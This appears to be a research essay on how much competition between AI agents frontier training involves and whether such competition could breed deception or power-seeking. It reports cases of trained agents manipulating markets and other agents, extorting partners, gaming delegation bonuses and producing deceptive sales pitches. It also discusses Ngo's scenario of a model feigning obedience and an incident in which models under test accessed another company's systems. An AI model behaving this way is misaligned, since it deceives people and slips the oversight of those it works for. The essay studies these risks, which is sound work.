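# How much competition between AI agents frontier training will involve

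## Why competition in training matters

In multi-agent training, several AI systems interact while they learn. This method has long been used in games, and programs became superhuman at Go partly by playing millions of matches against themselves. Frontier training, which is the training of the most capable general-purpose models at the leading companies, mostly involves giving one model at a time a task to solve. Some researchers fear that if competition between agents became a large part of frontier training, models might develop deception, aggression or a drive for dominance, even if they had picked up none of these from human writing. How far this fear applies to real systems depends on how much of this competition frontier training includes now and will include later.

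### How developers make a frontier model

Training begins with pretraining, in which developers have the model predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous quantity of text. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the next predictions slightly better. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), for example, describes a model pretrained on 30 trillion tokens of web pages, computer code, books, academic papers and news. The company tried to exclude anything written by an AI.

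Pretraining gives a model a great deal of knowledge, but Microsoft AI points out that it does not specify how the model should behave or carry out a long task. The model also absorbs human habits, including bad ones. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, mentions vengefulness and the common mistake of treating a negotiation as zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. The worry about competition in training is that it would produce vices even in a model whose pretraining data contained none.

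Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model acts as an agent. It takes actions, such as writing an answer, running a program or clicking through a website, and receives a score for the result, called a reward. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In an example from *Lecture 5* of the RLHF Book, part of an online course by the researcher Nathan Lambert, the prompt asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The model works out an answer, and a short program gives it a reward of 1 if the answer is 77. One such attempt, from prompt to reward, is called an episode. Developers run many episodes, often several on the same question, and strengthen whatever reasoning led to 77. Because the score comes from a mechanical check rather than anyone's opinion, it is called a verifiable reward. For coding tasks, unit tests, the small programs engineers use to check that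 software works, can provide this kind of reward.

Many tasks allow no such check. One example from the lecture is a request to explain opportunity cost, where the score has to come from learned judgments of clarity, accuracy and completeness. Lambert notes in the course textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that reasoning models, which think at length before they answer, still get a lot of training on human preferences as well as on verifiable rewards.

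Reinforcement learning used to be a minor last step in training. According to the RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, it became the main part of post-training in 2025, and in 2026 developers began training several specialist models and merging them into one. Microsoft AI trained three, one for science and mathematics, one for coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, Kantrowitz (2026) quotes a manager at Scale AI, which supplies training data to large developers, who said that reinforcement learning made up more than half of the company's training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. That figure covers one supplier's work and is weak evidence of how developers divide their computing power, but the shift towards reinforcement learning is clear.

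Much of this work consists of building environments, which are practice versions of the places where the model will later operate. Kantrowitz explains that trainers teach a model to use banking websites by building nearly every step a customer could take and letting the model try them. Such an environment has a goal and a check on whether the model reached it, but usually no opponent. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it intends to keep its agents isolated from one another in most training and evaluation settings. For "some fraction of samples" it lets a model delegate work to other agents, which can then exchange messages, but these agents are collaborating on a single task rather than competing.

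### The argument in three premises

The fear of re-evolved vices rests on three premises, and any one of them could fail while the others held:

1. Competition among agents rewards social vices, meaning dispositions to gain at others' expense, such as deceiving, bullying, colluding against outsiders or seeking dominance.
2. The training of general-purpose models will contain enough such competition to shape them.
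3. What a model learns in competition survives the rest of its training and remains in the version that the developer releases.

Support for the claim that competition rewards vice comes partly from biology. Hammond and colleagues think it plausible that humans evolved vengefulness, aggression, dishonesty and spite towards out-groups because those traits helped them in conflicts with other humans. They think machine learning might have a similar effect if developers select agents on their performance relative to others, so that one agent's loss is another's gain, or give agents conflicting objectives, such as control of the same limited resource. In two small experiments, agents learned to manipulate others without being asked to. Hammond and colleagues describe one by Shearer and co-workers, in which an agent trained only to maximise profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, misleading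 other traders about the state of the market. In the other, by Blumenkamp and Prorok, an agent whose interests partly conflicted with those of its fellows learned to manipulate them through their shared communication channel. But these were narrow systems that had not been trained on human text, and large language models may not react in the same way.

The main argument that goals learned earlier in training can survive fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of tasks) comes from Richard Ngo's *Multi-agent safety* (2020). Ngo compares human evolution to a very long pretraining and a person's education to a brief fine-tuning. A few years of schooling make people good at modern jobs without removing the drives that evolution gave them. Suppose an agent spent most of its training in a simulated world where gathering resources nearly always helped, and its developer then fine-tuned it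 to run a company without hoarding anything for itself. The agent could lose the old goal, or it could keep the goal and work out that pretending to obey is the best way to serve it for now. Ngo thinks the second outcome is more likely because it takes only one further inference, whereas the first requires removing something that training reinforced for a very long time.

The comparison depends on which phase of training is the long one. Ngo imagined agents that acquire general intelligence by competing and cooperating in rich simulations, which in 2020 was a serious candidate for the route to advanced AI. Today, the long phase is instead spent predicting human text, and any competition would come afterwards, when the text has already shaped the model. By Ngo's reasoning, the model's deep-seated habits should then come from the text. However, what a model learns late is followed by less training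 that might weaken it. Hammond and colleagues list as an open question whether the effects of competitive training persist after fine-tuning. The relevant experiments are covered later, in the discussion of how much competition would be enough.

### Selection, reciprocity and domestication

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety makes the best-known case that competition breeds bad character in AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for evolution by natural selection, which are that individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. The conditions don't require genes, and Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three because there are many different ones, developers build new systems on old ones, and users adopt some and abandon others. He adds that natural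 selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that competition may weaken the safety measures people would otherwise use to steer the outcome. If so, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to describe behavior, without implying intent. Male lions that killed other males' cubs left more offspring, so the behavior spread without the lions understanding genetics. In his AI example, one business agent is told never to break the law and another is told not to get caught breaking it. The second has more options, so it will occasionally earn more, and companies under pressure from rivals will tend to copy it.

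The main reply is that competition also produces cooperation. When the same individuals meet repeatedly, helping someone can benefit the helper because the other may return the favour, which biologists call direct reciprocity. Helping while others watch can also benefit the helper through reputation, because individuals known to be helpful receive more help. IBTimes UK's *Google's DeepMind tests AI vs AI to see if they become 'aggressive'* describes comparable behaviour in learning agents, from a 2017 experiment that included a hunting game called Wolfpack. Both wolves earned a reward if both were near the prey at the capture, while a wolf that caught it alone risked losing the carcass to scavengers. More capable agents cooperated more. The researchers concluded that agents can become more aggressive or more cooperative depending on the rules and the stakes.

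The starting character of the agents also seems to matter. Hammond and colleagues report an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which language models played a repeated game where each player gains by being selfish but all do better if all cooperate. Successful strategies passed to the next generation of players. The same selection process gave different results for each model. Populations of Anthropic's Claude kept cooperating at rates of around 80 to 90%, while those of OpenAI's GPT-4 began at about 70% and declined, and those of Google's Gemini were often below 60%. The models are now old, and only their strategies were inherited, with no retraining.

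Hendrycks anticipates the point about reciprocity. He says reciprocity may well lead AI systems to cooperate with one another, but will extend to humans only as long as humans have something to offer in return, just as people cooperate with each other but rarely with ravens. He is also wary of competition between groups, because it encourages kindness within a group and viciousness towards outsiders. This limits the reply, since agents that learned to be fair to each other and unite against everyone else would have acquired a social vice through cooperation.

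Another objection is that people direct the selection of AI systems. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich grant that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but regard those conditions as a bare minimum. They argue that the more an evolutionary process is directed by intelligent planning, the less it resembles the blind selection that shaped lions. They prefer to compare AI development to domestication, in which breeders choose the traits they want, such as docility. But they agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could pose a grave danger if they went feral and reproduced without human supervision. *Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, makes nearly the same distinction between "breeder" scenarios, where people impose the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment.

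The two camps disagree about how reassuring this is. Müller and colleagues, quoted in Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), object that farmers bred animals for traits like coat colour or milk, which had no bearing on whether the farmer stayed in control, whereas developers breed AI for cognitive ability, which does. Boudry answers that decades of selection for stronger chess programs have not made them any harder to control. This is weak support, since a chess program can only play chess. His stronger point is that any evolutionary account of deception must show that deceptive agents outcompete honest ones over many generations, under the selection process that actually operates. He argues that developers currently respond to deception by retraining against it, so deceiving puts an AI at a disadvantage. That argument applies only to deception that developers notice.

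Training is a very clear case of selective breeding, because the developer picks the tasks, writes the reward and decides which version to keep. This partly supports Boudry and Friederich, but breeding can also select for aggression, as it has in fighting dogs. Suppose a developer wants a better negotiator and decides that the cheapest method is to have copies of a model bargain against each other for opposed rewards. Although people direct every step, the training still reinforces whatever behaviour wins the negotiation, including bluffing that nobody asked for.

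### Why the amount and the kind of competition decide the matter

Hendrycks's argument does not show that training will contain such contests. The selection he describes is mostly between products, as companies and armed forces adopt some agents and drop others, and it could favour a ruthless agent trained only on mathematics problems, without other agents. Even if his critics are right about the market, some developer could still run zero-sum tournaments in-house. Claims about frontier training therefore need separate evidence.

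The amount of competition also determines whether the worry is practical. The claims that competition rewards vices and that those vices persist apply only to models trained against other models. If developers never train general-purpose models this way, both claims could be true without making any released model worse. If they do so on a large scale, testing the claims experimentally becomes urgent. Even with little competition, models could still inherit vices from human text. There is also the instrumental convergence argument, which holds that even without competition in training, a capable system might seek self-preservation and power because they are useful for almost any goal. Boudry thinks this argument is weak, but many people who worry about AI risk consider it central.

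An answer has to include how often models compete during training. Meeting an opponent in every second episode is different from meeting one in ten thousand, and the frequency can change quickly, as the growth of reinforcement learning at Scale AI suggests. The type of contest also matters. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, learned only by playing against itself. Its training was entirely competitive, but it gave no opening for lies, because both players see the whole board and cannot talk. In bargaining, each side knows things that the other does not, and Hammond and colleagues observe that private knowledge combined with diverging interests gives agents a reason to mislead. A modest number of bargaining episodes might therefore do more to teach deception than any number of games of Go.

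Competitive pressure requires, roughly, that agents interact and have opposed rewards, so having several agents is not enough to create it. Agents that share a reward have little to gain by deceiving one another, but agents with opposed rewards may have a lot to gain, depending on what actions they can take and whether they will meet again.

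## What counts as competitive pressure

Competitive pressure starts with interaction and opposed rewards, but these alone do not settle whether a contest could give a released model any social vices. Five conditions together describe the training that the fear of re-evolved vices is about:

1. The agents interact, so that what one does can change what another sees or can achieve.
2. Their rewards are opposed, at least in part.
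3. The opponent adapts.
4. The task leaves room for social strategies such as bluffing, threats or betrayal.
5. The updates reach the weights (the internal numbers) of the general-purpose model.

A model stays under competitive pressure when its opponent keeps adapting. What it can learn from that pressure depends on how much room it has to use social strategies. If the training doesn't update the general-purpose model, hardly anyone outside the laboratory will encounter its effects.

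### Interaction

Two agents haggling over a price interact, because each offer changes the other's options. Agents can also share a scenario without interacting. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, put 540 language-model agents into groups of four and told each group that it was drawing on a common stock of materials. But the software gave every agent whatever it asked for, up to a fixed maximum, and the stock could never collapse. As Downes and colleagues point out, no agent could affect what another got. None of the agents adopted a strategy of always taking the maximum, but this is poor evidence of how they would treat a rival, because taking the maximum would not have hurt the others.

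### Opposed rewards

Suppose two agents, A and B, agree to a trade, and each can deliver what it promised or cheat. If both deliver, each earns 3 points. If only one cheats, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. If both cheat, each earns 1. Whether the agents are rivals depends on how the developer turns these points into rewards. In the tables below, A's reward comes first.

When each agent's reward is its own points, the rewards are mixed:

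| | B delivers | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A delivers | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A cheats | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, each agent does better by cheating, whatever its partner does, but both do better if they both deliver than if they both cheat. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma.

When each agent's reward is its own points minus the other's, the game becomes zero-sum:

| | B delivers | B cheats |
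|---|---|---|
| A delivers | 0, 0 | −5, +5 |
| A cheats | +5, −5 | 0, 0 |

Honest trade no longer has any value to either agent, because only getting ahead counts.

When both agents receive the total, the rewards are shared:

| | B delivers | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A delivers | 6, 6 | 5, 5 |
| A cheats | 5, 5 | 2, 2 |

Now an agent that cheats lowers its own reward, so delivering is always better.

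Zero-sum rewards fully meet the condition for competitive pressure, mixed rewards partly meet it, and shared rewards don't meet it. Hammond and colleagues write in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that most real interactions are mixed, and they warn against confusing symmetric goals with identical ones. Two agents competing for a prize only one can win have symmetric goals, but their goals would be identical only if they were on a team that won or lost together.

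Agents with a shared goal can still fail. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned one model on American driving rules, under which cars move right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. The two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the fine-tuning. Neither model had anything to gain from blocking the road, so a bad joint outcome doesn't by itself show that agents are competing.

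### Opponents that adapt

A scripted opponent that always makes the same moves is a kind of puzzle. Once the learner finds a way to beat it, there is little more to learn. An opponent that is also learning will learn to counter that strategy, so the learner has to find another. Self-play, in which a model trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, provides this kind of opponent.

An opponent can also adapt without any change to its weights, by adjusting its play during an episode. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) reports experiments with a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which some agents trained against a partner of this kind. The partner's weights were frozen, but it worked out during the game whom it was facing and responded accordingly. The agents learned to extort it, exploiting its willingness to adjust to take the larger share of the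 reward. When two of these extortionists later trained against each other, they moved towards cooperation. Exploitation can therefore stop being rewarding when the partner also learns between episodes. Adaptation makes competitive pressure last longer, but it doesn't necessarily make the agents more exploitative.

### Room for social strategies

Chess does not meet this condition, as the AlphaZero case showed. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game of the same name that does. Each player has a secret objective and can negotiate private deals that nobody has to keep. In more than 1,100 games, language-model agents were significantly more reliable partners than the human players. They also bargained less hard, accepting 67.6% of deals without a counteroffer, compared with 56.3% for humans. Current models will therefore not necessarily betray a partner when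 they have the chance. But these models had not trained on the game, and training that rewarded victory might change how they play.

Mixed rewards can leave more room for betrayal than zero-sum ones. In a two-player zero-sum game, neither side has much reason to believe the other's promises. When both can gain from a deal, they have a reason to trust each other, and an agent can abuse that trust. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) associates problems of trust, deception and commitment with mixed motives. But bluffing about hidden information can still help an agent win a zero-sum game. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) describes a research setting in which language agents train on two-player conversational games. The winner receives +1 and the loser −1, and each side has private information, which leaves plenty of room for deceit.

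### Updates that reach the general-purpose model

O'Neill and colleagues raised their agents' win rate from 22.2% to 32.7% by rewriting the instructions. The weights stayed the same, so nothing the agents did in the game affected the model that other people use. Downes and colleagues point out more generally that a frozen model can react to a falling balance in its prompt, but the experience does not change how it will act next time.

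The training of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, meets the condition, although it involved no opponent. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards directly to a general-purpose base model. The developers also had an intermediate version write answers and used the best ones as training data.

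Competition can also shape the main model indirectly. A developer could train a separate bargaining specialist through competition, then train the main model on the specialist's transcripts or merge the two models' weights. Either method would count as competitive pressure, but a bargaining program that the developer sells separately and never uses to train or modify the main model would not.

If training meets all five conditions, the amount of competition can be measured as a share of episodes or as a share of training compute (the computing work that training uses), and the two can differ widely. Suppose one reinforcement-learning episode in a hundred is a negotiation between two copies of a model and takes 50 times as much computing as an ordinary task. Competition then makes up 1% of the episodes but about a third of the reinforcement-learning compute. If reinforcement learning is half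 of all training compute, competition accounts for about a sixth of the total. OpenAI's phrase for how often agents may work together, "some fraction of samples", doesn't specify either share.

### Relative scoring in GRPO

One very common training method looks competitive on paper. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, has a model attempt the same question several times and scores each attempt against the others. An older method trained a second model, usually about as large as the first, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO saves that expense by using the group's average. The score, called the advantage, is

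Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and mean(r) and std(r) are the average and the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the rewards in the group. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

If only the first of four attempts is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct attempt's advantage is (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each of the others has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. If the second attempt had also been correct, the mean and standard deviation would both be 0.5, so the first attempt's advantage would drop to +1 and each failure's to −1. One attempt's success lowers the others' advantages, and the advantages always add up to zero.

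Even so, no attempt has access to another or can interfere with it. An attempt can score higher only by getting the answer right, which would be rewarded without the comparison too. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* why the subtraction is harmless here. If an attempt's reward depends on that attempt alone, subtracting the group mean reduces random noise in the updates and leaves their average direction unchanged. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales the whole group without changing the ranking of attempts. Because the attempts do not interact competitively, this relative scoring does not count as competitive pressure.

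This changes if an answer's reward depends on the other answers in its group. Some researchers give a bonus to answers that differ from the others, to keep a model from repeating itself. Gao and colleagues prove that GRPO then trains the model to make each answer beat the others. It penalises an answer that raises the others' rewards and favours one that lowers them, which biologists call spite. With two answers, each is in effect scored on its own reward minus the other's, the same subtraction that made the trading game zero-sum. If two good answers differ, both earn the bonus, so it cancels out and has no effect.

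The harm in their experiments was that the model's answers became less varied. They trained a model with 9 billion parameters to answer survey questions in the same proportions as the people of a given country. With two attempts per question, GRPO pushed it towards always giving the majority answer, and its error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. A corrected method that credits each answer for its effect on the whole group cut the error to 0.08. The attempts had opposed rewards but could not communicate or interfere with one another, so deception could not increase an attempt's reward.

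Relative scoring avoids competition only while attempts at the same question can't communicate. OpenAI found rare cases in training where agents collaborated despite having no multi-agent tools. If attempts could communicate while GRPO scored them against each other, an agent that helped another attempt would lower its own advantage, and one that misled another attempt could raise it. Ordinary relative scoring would then become competition without the developer planning it.

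GRPO can also train a model in a real contest. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) applies it to games in which players try to work out one another's hidden roles. GRPO compares a group of attempts, each a separate playthrough. The opponents are the other players within each playthrough, and any pressure to lie comes from the game, not from GRPO's formula.

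It is less clear whether a tournament between finished attempts counts as competitive pressure. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a method from the Chinese company Alibaba, trains agents on open-ended tasks such as planning a trip. A judge model that scores such plans one at a time tends to give them all nearly the same mark, and random error hides the differences. ArenaRL therefore has the judge compare plans in pairs, and the winners advance through a knockout bracket. The developers call this an "adversarial arena", and each plan can win only if another loses. But the plans are finished before the judge compares them, so the model is under pressure to write plans the judge prefers and has no opportunity to outmanoeuvre another agent.

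### Graders, customers, companies and teams

A model in training may be able to deceive its grader, especially if the grader is another language model. But the grader is normally fixed and isn't rewarded for catching the model, so it is not a competitor. Retraining the grader makes it adapt, but doesn't necessarily make it a competitor. *DeepSeekMath* describes a training variant in which developers keep updating the reward model on new answers from the model being trained. The reward model is trained to grade accurately, which works against the other model only when that model tries to get credit it has not earned. Two models are in competition if a developer rewards one for getting errors past the other and rewards the other for catching them.

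A simulated customer with fixed behaviour doesn't count as competitive pressure for similar reasons. It may haggle, but it has no reward of its own and does not learn. Training against such customers can still encourage dishonesty. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had a model write two sales pitches for the same product and showed both to 20 simulated customers, all played by a frozen OpenAI model. They then trained the first model on whichever pitch the majority preferred. For one model, sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%, though the absolute change in deception was small, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%. A parallel experiment with social media posts had larger but inconsistent effects. The share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% for one model and fell from 7.78% to 5.53% for another.

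El and Zou describe this as competition for an audience, and the pitches do compete in the sense that only one wins. But neither pitch can respond to the other. The dishonesty more likely comes from customers rewarding claims they cannot check, and training on a single pitch scored by its sales might well have produced it too. Training can therefore produce a social vice without competitive pressure, so finding deception in a model does not show that it learned to deceive by competing.

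Two companies competing for the top of a leaderboard can each train their models entirely on mathematics and coding tasks, with rewards that don't depend on the other's results. Much of Hendrycks's argument is based on this kind of rivalry. It can lead to competition in training, for example if a company that has fallen behind tries zero-sum tournaments to catch up. It can also lead a company to shorten its safety tests, which has nothing to do with opponents in training. A race between companies is therefore not evidence that their models train against each other.

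Teams that cooperate internally and compete with other teams meet the definition. If every member of the winning team receives +1 and every member of the losing team receives −1, an agent has no reason to deceive its teammates but may have good reason to deceive its opponents. Counting only interactions within each team would miss the competition between teams. Averaging over all pairs of agents would also miss it, because in a five-on-five match 20 of the 45 pairs are teammates with identical rewards.

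### How other researchers draw the lines

Hammond and colleagues classify risks by whether people want the agents to cooperate or compete, and by whether the agents' objectives are the same, partly overlapping or completely opposed. They call it miscoordination when agents with the same objective fail to work together, as with the two drivers. They call it conflict when agents with partly overlapping objectives miss an outcome that would have been better for some and worse for none, and collusion when agents cooperate where people want competition, as between sellers in a market. This scheme suits systems already in use, but it leaves out whether anyone is updating the agents' weights, which is essential to a question about training.

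Hammond and colleagues also use "competitive pressure" more broadly. They distinguish it from selection pressure, which changes agents over time, and note that it can exist even when agents cannot adapt. Two frozen agents bidding for the same contract would be under competitive pressure in this sense, though they would not meet the five conditions. A knockout tournament between travel plans could also qualify, even though the plans never interact, because Hammond and colleagues count selection on relative performance as competitive.

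Other classifications leave out more of what matters here. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides systems into cooperative, competitive and mixed-motive, which closely matches the three kinds of reward but does not separate training from use. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a scheme by Bisconti and others that sorts collective risks into micro, meso and macro levels. The scheme highlights failures that emerge from a group even when each member follows its own rules, whether or not the members are rivals.

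The label "multi-agent reinforcement learning" can be especially misleading. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (Su and Wu, 2026) uses it for splitting one task among specialised models, such as a planner, a solver and a checker that take turns. In this setup, each specialist has its own reward function, and training maximises the average across all of them. A developer could train a frontier model this way in every episode without ever giving one agent an incentive to beat another.

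## Training agents to work in teams

At least two developers, OpenAI and Moonshot AI, have confirmed that they train general-purpose models to collaborate with other agents on a task. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, has described its method in far more detail than OpenAI.

### What developers have disclosed

OpenAI's remark about "some fraction of samples" comes from its August 2026 account of a security incident that July, in which models under test gained access to another company's systems. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI adds that its frontier models learn to communicate through a special collaboration tool. A model can use the tool to launch a small number of subagents, which each take on part of the job to finish it faster.

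*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* surveyed how developers train agent teams in May 2026. Moonshot's was the only industrial system it covered whose maker had openly disclosed training the agent in charge of a team. The survey cited OpenAI's coding product, Codex, as an example of agents working in parallel, but did not credit OpenAI with any public objective for training them together. Three months later, while explaining something that had gone wrong, OpenAI confirmed that it trains frontier models to collaborate. A developer can evidently do this kind of training without publishing anything about it, so other companies' silence is only weak evidence that they don't do it.

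The use of agent teams in products is also weak evidence, because a developer can build a team from models that never trained together. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Researcher* describes the usual method, in which developers assign roles to specialised agents and coordinate them through prompts without changing the models' weights.

OpenAI's description of its training mentions only a "small number" of subagents, but the company used 10,000 agents to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, producing 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. Shortly afterward, Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, told Patel (2026), in *Noam Brown*, that there is not yet very good science on how teams behave at the larger scale.

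Brown's explanation for why OpenAI wants teams of agents is speed, not rivalry. Models tend to give better answers the longer they think, but nobody wants to wait three years for a reply. Splitting the thinking among many agents shortens the wait, though it is less efficient than one long train of thought because no single agent has all the context.

### How agents share work and credit

A language model responds to the text in its context, which includes its instructions, its own earlier work and the results of any tools it has used. One agent influences another when software places the first agent's message in the second agent's context. The receiving model gets a subagent's report in much the same way as it gets search results. Developers don't have to impose much structure on these exchanges. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* announcement, for instance, describes a team with no predefined roles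 or hand-written workflow, in which the lead agent decides which agent does what.

Training such a team is harder than running it, because the reward usually arrives once, for the final result, and the developer has to work out which agents deserve it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Suppose ten agents each do one part of a job, each independently gets its part right 90% of the time, and the final answer is correct only if all ten parts are. The team succeeds in about 35% of episodes (0.9¹⁰). When it fails, about 1.5 agents on average have made a mistake, but a shared reward of zero discourages what all ten did.

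Over enough episodes, the reward still favours good work. An agent that does its part correctly is on a successful team 39% of the time, while an agent that makes a mistake never is. But the agent that does its part correctly still receives a zero in 61% of its episodes because of its teammates' mistakes. Distinguishing good work from bad takes more training episodes as the team grows.

Developers can avoid having to divide credit among agents by training one member of the team and freezing the rest. Moonshot trains the leader. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey, describes the reverse, in which developers train a helper and freeze the main agent. For example, a search agent called QAgent earns a reward of 1 if the frozen main model answers correctly using the documents QAgent found, and 0 if it doesn't.

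*AgentJet* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents software from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab for the harder case of training several different models in one team, such as a large model that plans and a smaller one that carries out the plan. In one study, a team translates academic texts by proposing, reviewing and modifying drafts, and the developers use this teamwork to train a single model that can later work alone. An agent that works alone in a product may therefore have been trained in a team. Alibaba also makes the Qwen models, but the existence of this software does not show that the company used it to train them.

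### Kimi K2.5, step by step

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's technical report on a model with about a trillion parameters, describes a method called parallel-agent reinforcement learning, or PARL. *How Kimi, Cursor, and Chroma Train Agentic Models with RL* sets out how the agents divide up a task. With the training update added, an episode goes like this:

1. The lead agent, known as the orchestrator, receives a task, such as gathering facts from many websites.
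2. It either does the work itself or creates subagents, writing instructions for each and assigning them parts of the task.
3. The subagents work at the same time, each with its own separate context.
4. The orchestrator collects their results and either writes a final answer or sends out another round of work.
5. Training scores the episode and updates only the orchestrator.

The subagents are models saved earlier in training, and their weights stay fixed. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* compares the arrangement to a football team in which only the coach improves. Moonshot keeps the weights fixed because training all the agents at once tends to be unstable, and because the final result is a poor measure of how well each agent did. A team can reach the right answer despite a subagent's mistake. To save computing power, the company began with small subagents and switched to larger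 ones later.

The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, measures how well the team did the task. The other two help the orchestrator learn to delegate, and the weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much they count. Moonshot added r_parallel, a bonus for creating subagents, because an orchestrator can otherwise get stuck doing everything itself. But the orchestrator can exploit this bonus by creating many subagents with nothing useful to do, so r_finish rewards subtasks that the subagents complete. Moonshot gradually reduces both weights to zero, so by the end of training only r_perf counts.

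Moonshot also limits the length of an episode by counting what it calls critical steps, which favours a sensible division of labour. For each stage of the work, these are the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to launch three subagents, which need 10, 12 and 40 steps. The stage counts as 1 + 40 = 41 critical steps, although the agents take 63 steps in all. If the orchestrator instead splits the longest job evenly between two subagents, the total is still 63, but the number of critical steps falls to 1 + 20 = 21. Adding idle subagents would not reduce that number.

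Moonshot wrote training tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within its limits, including broad searches across many sources and analysis of very long documents. The prompts included no instruction to delegate. During training, the orchestrator's accuracy and its use of parallel work rose together.

Working in a team improved K2.5's scores, but by less than the headline comparison suggests. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, K2.5 scored 60.6% as a single agent and 78.4% with a team. However, a single agent that cleared old material out of its context reached 74.9%, only 3.5 points below the team. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many items, the score rose from 72.7% to 79.0% with a team, which finished up to 4.5 times faster. These comparisons don't separate the benefit of having a team from the benefit of training its orchestrator, and an untrained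 orchestrator with the same subagents might have achieved part of the gain.

### What changed with Kimi K3

Moonshot released a larger successor, Kimi K3, in July 2026. The abstract of its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), highlights reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks at several levels of reasoning effort. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot trained nine specialist models, one for each combination of three subject areas and three effort levels, then distilled them into one model by training it to reproduce the specialists' behaviour.

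It is unclear whether any of the nine learned through PARL. The abstract doesn't mention the method, and neither does the list of post-training components in Rots (2026), *Kimi K3*, an independent attempt to rebuild the system from the report. Summaries leave things out, so Moonshot may still have used the method. If it trained an agentic specialist this way, distillation could have passed what that specialist learned to the released model.

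K3 can lead a team once it is in use. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announcement describes more than 20 subagents working at once to analyze 391 gravitational-wave events. The company has also raised its limit on team size, from 100 subagents for K2.5 to the 300 given in *Introducing Kimi Agent*. But a model can manage subagents by following a prompt, so we can't tell from these figures how Moonshot AI trained K3.

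### Why this is not competitive pressure

K2.5's team training meets some of the five conditions for competitive pressure. The agents interact, since the orchestrator assigns the subagents' work and their reports affect what it does next. They communicate in ordinary language, so they could mislead one another. And the training updates the general-purpose model, because the orchestrator is K2.5 itself.

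In PARL, the orchestrator does better when its subagents do better, so their rewards are not opposed. The subagents are frozen, so there is also no opponent that adapts. PARL uses relative scoring, but as with GRPO, this creates no rivalry as long as the attempts stay separate. When the subagents are earlier versions of the same model, PARL counts as a cooperative form of self-play. Brown's 2025 discussion with Latent Space about the limits of self-play beyond Go and chess concerned the competitive form.

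OpenAI has published less, so conclusions about its training are less certain. Its technical report describes training with the collaboration tool as a setting where working with other agents is beneficial. That suggests the agents' rewards rise and fall together, but OpenAI has not explained how it divides the reward or whether it updates every agent in a team.

An attempt to solve the credit assignment problem can turn teammates into rivals. Suppose three agents each propose a repair to a piece of software, and the developer rewards only the agent whose repair the team adopts. Although the task would still look like teamwork, each agent would gain from having its own repair chosen over a better one. It might exaggerate its repair's merits or withhold information that would help the others.

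A developer can avoid this by rewarding each agent for the difference it makes to the team's score. If the team scores 0.8 with an agent's contribution and would have scored 0.5 without it, the agent's reward is 0.3. Sabotaging a teammate would lower the team's score, so an agent would gain nothing from it, at least if the developer can accurately estimate what the team would have scored without that agent. This estimate takes a lot of compute, because the developer may have to run the episode again without the agent. Rewarding the winner takes less, so even a developer with no interest in competition has a practical reason to introduce some.

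The same software can also train agents to compete. Fu and colleagues tested *AgentJet* on Werewolves, a social deduction game in which a few players secretly try to eliminate the rest. If a developer trained both sides and released the resulting model for general use, the training would meet all five conditions. A company that can already train agents in teams needs little more than a different game and reward to set one team against another.

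### Loyalty to the team

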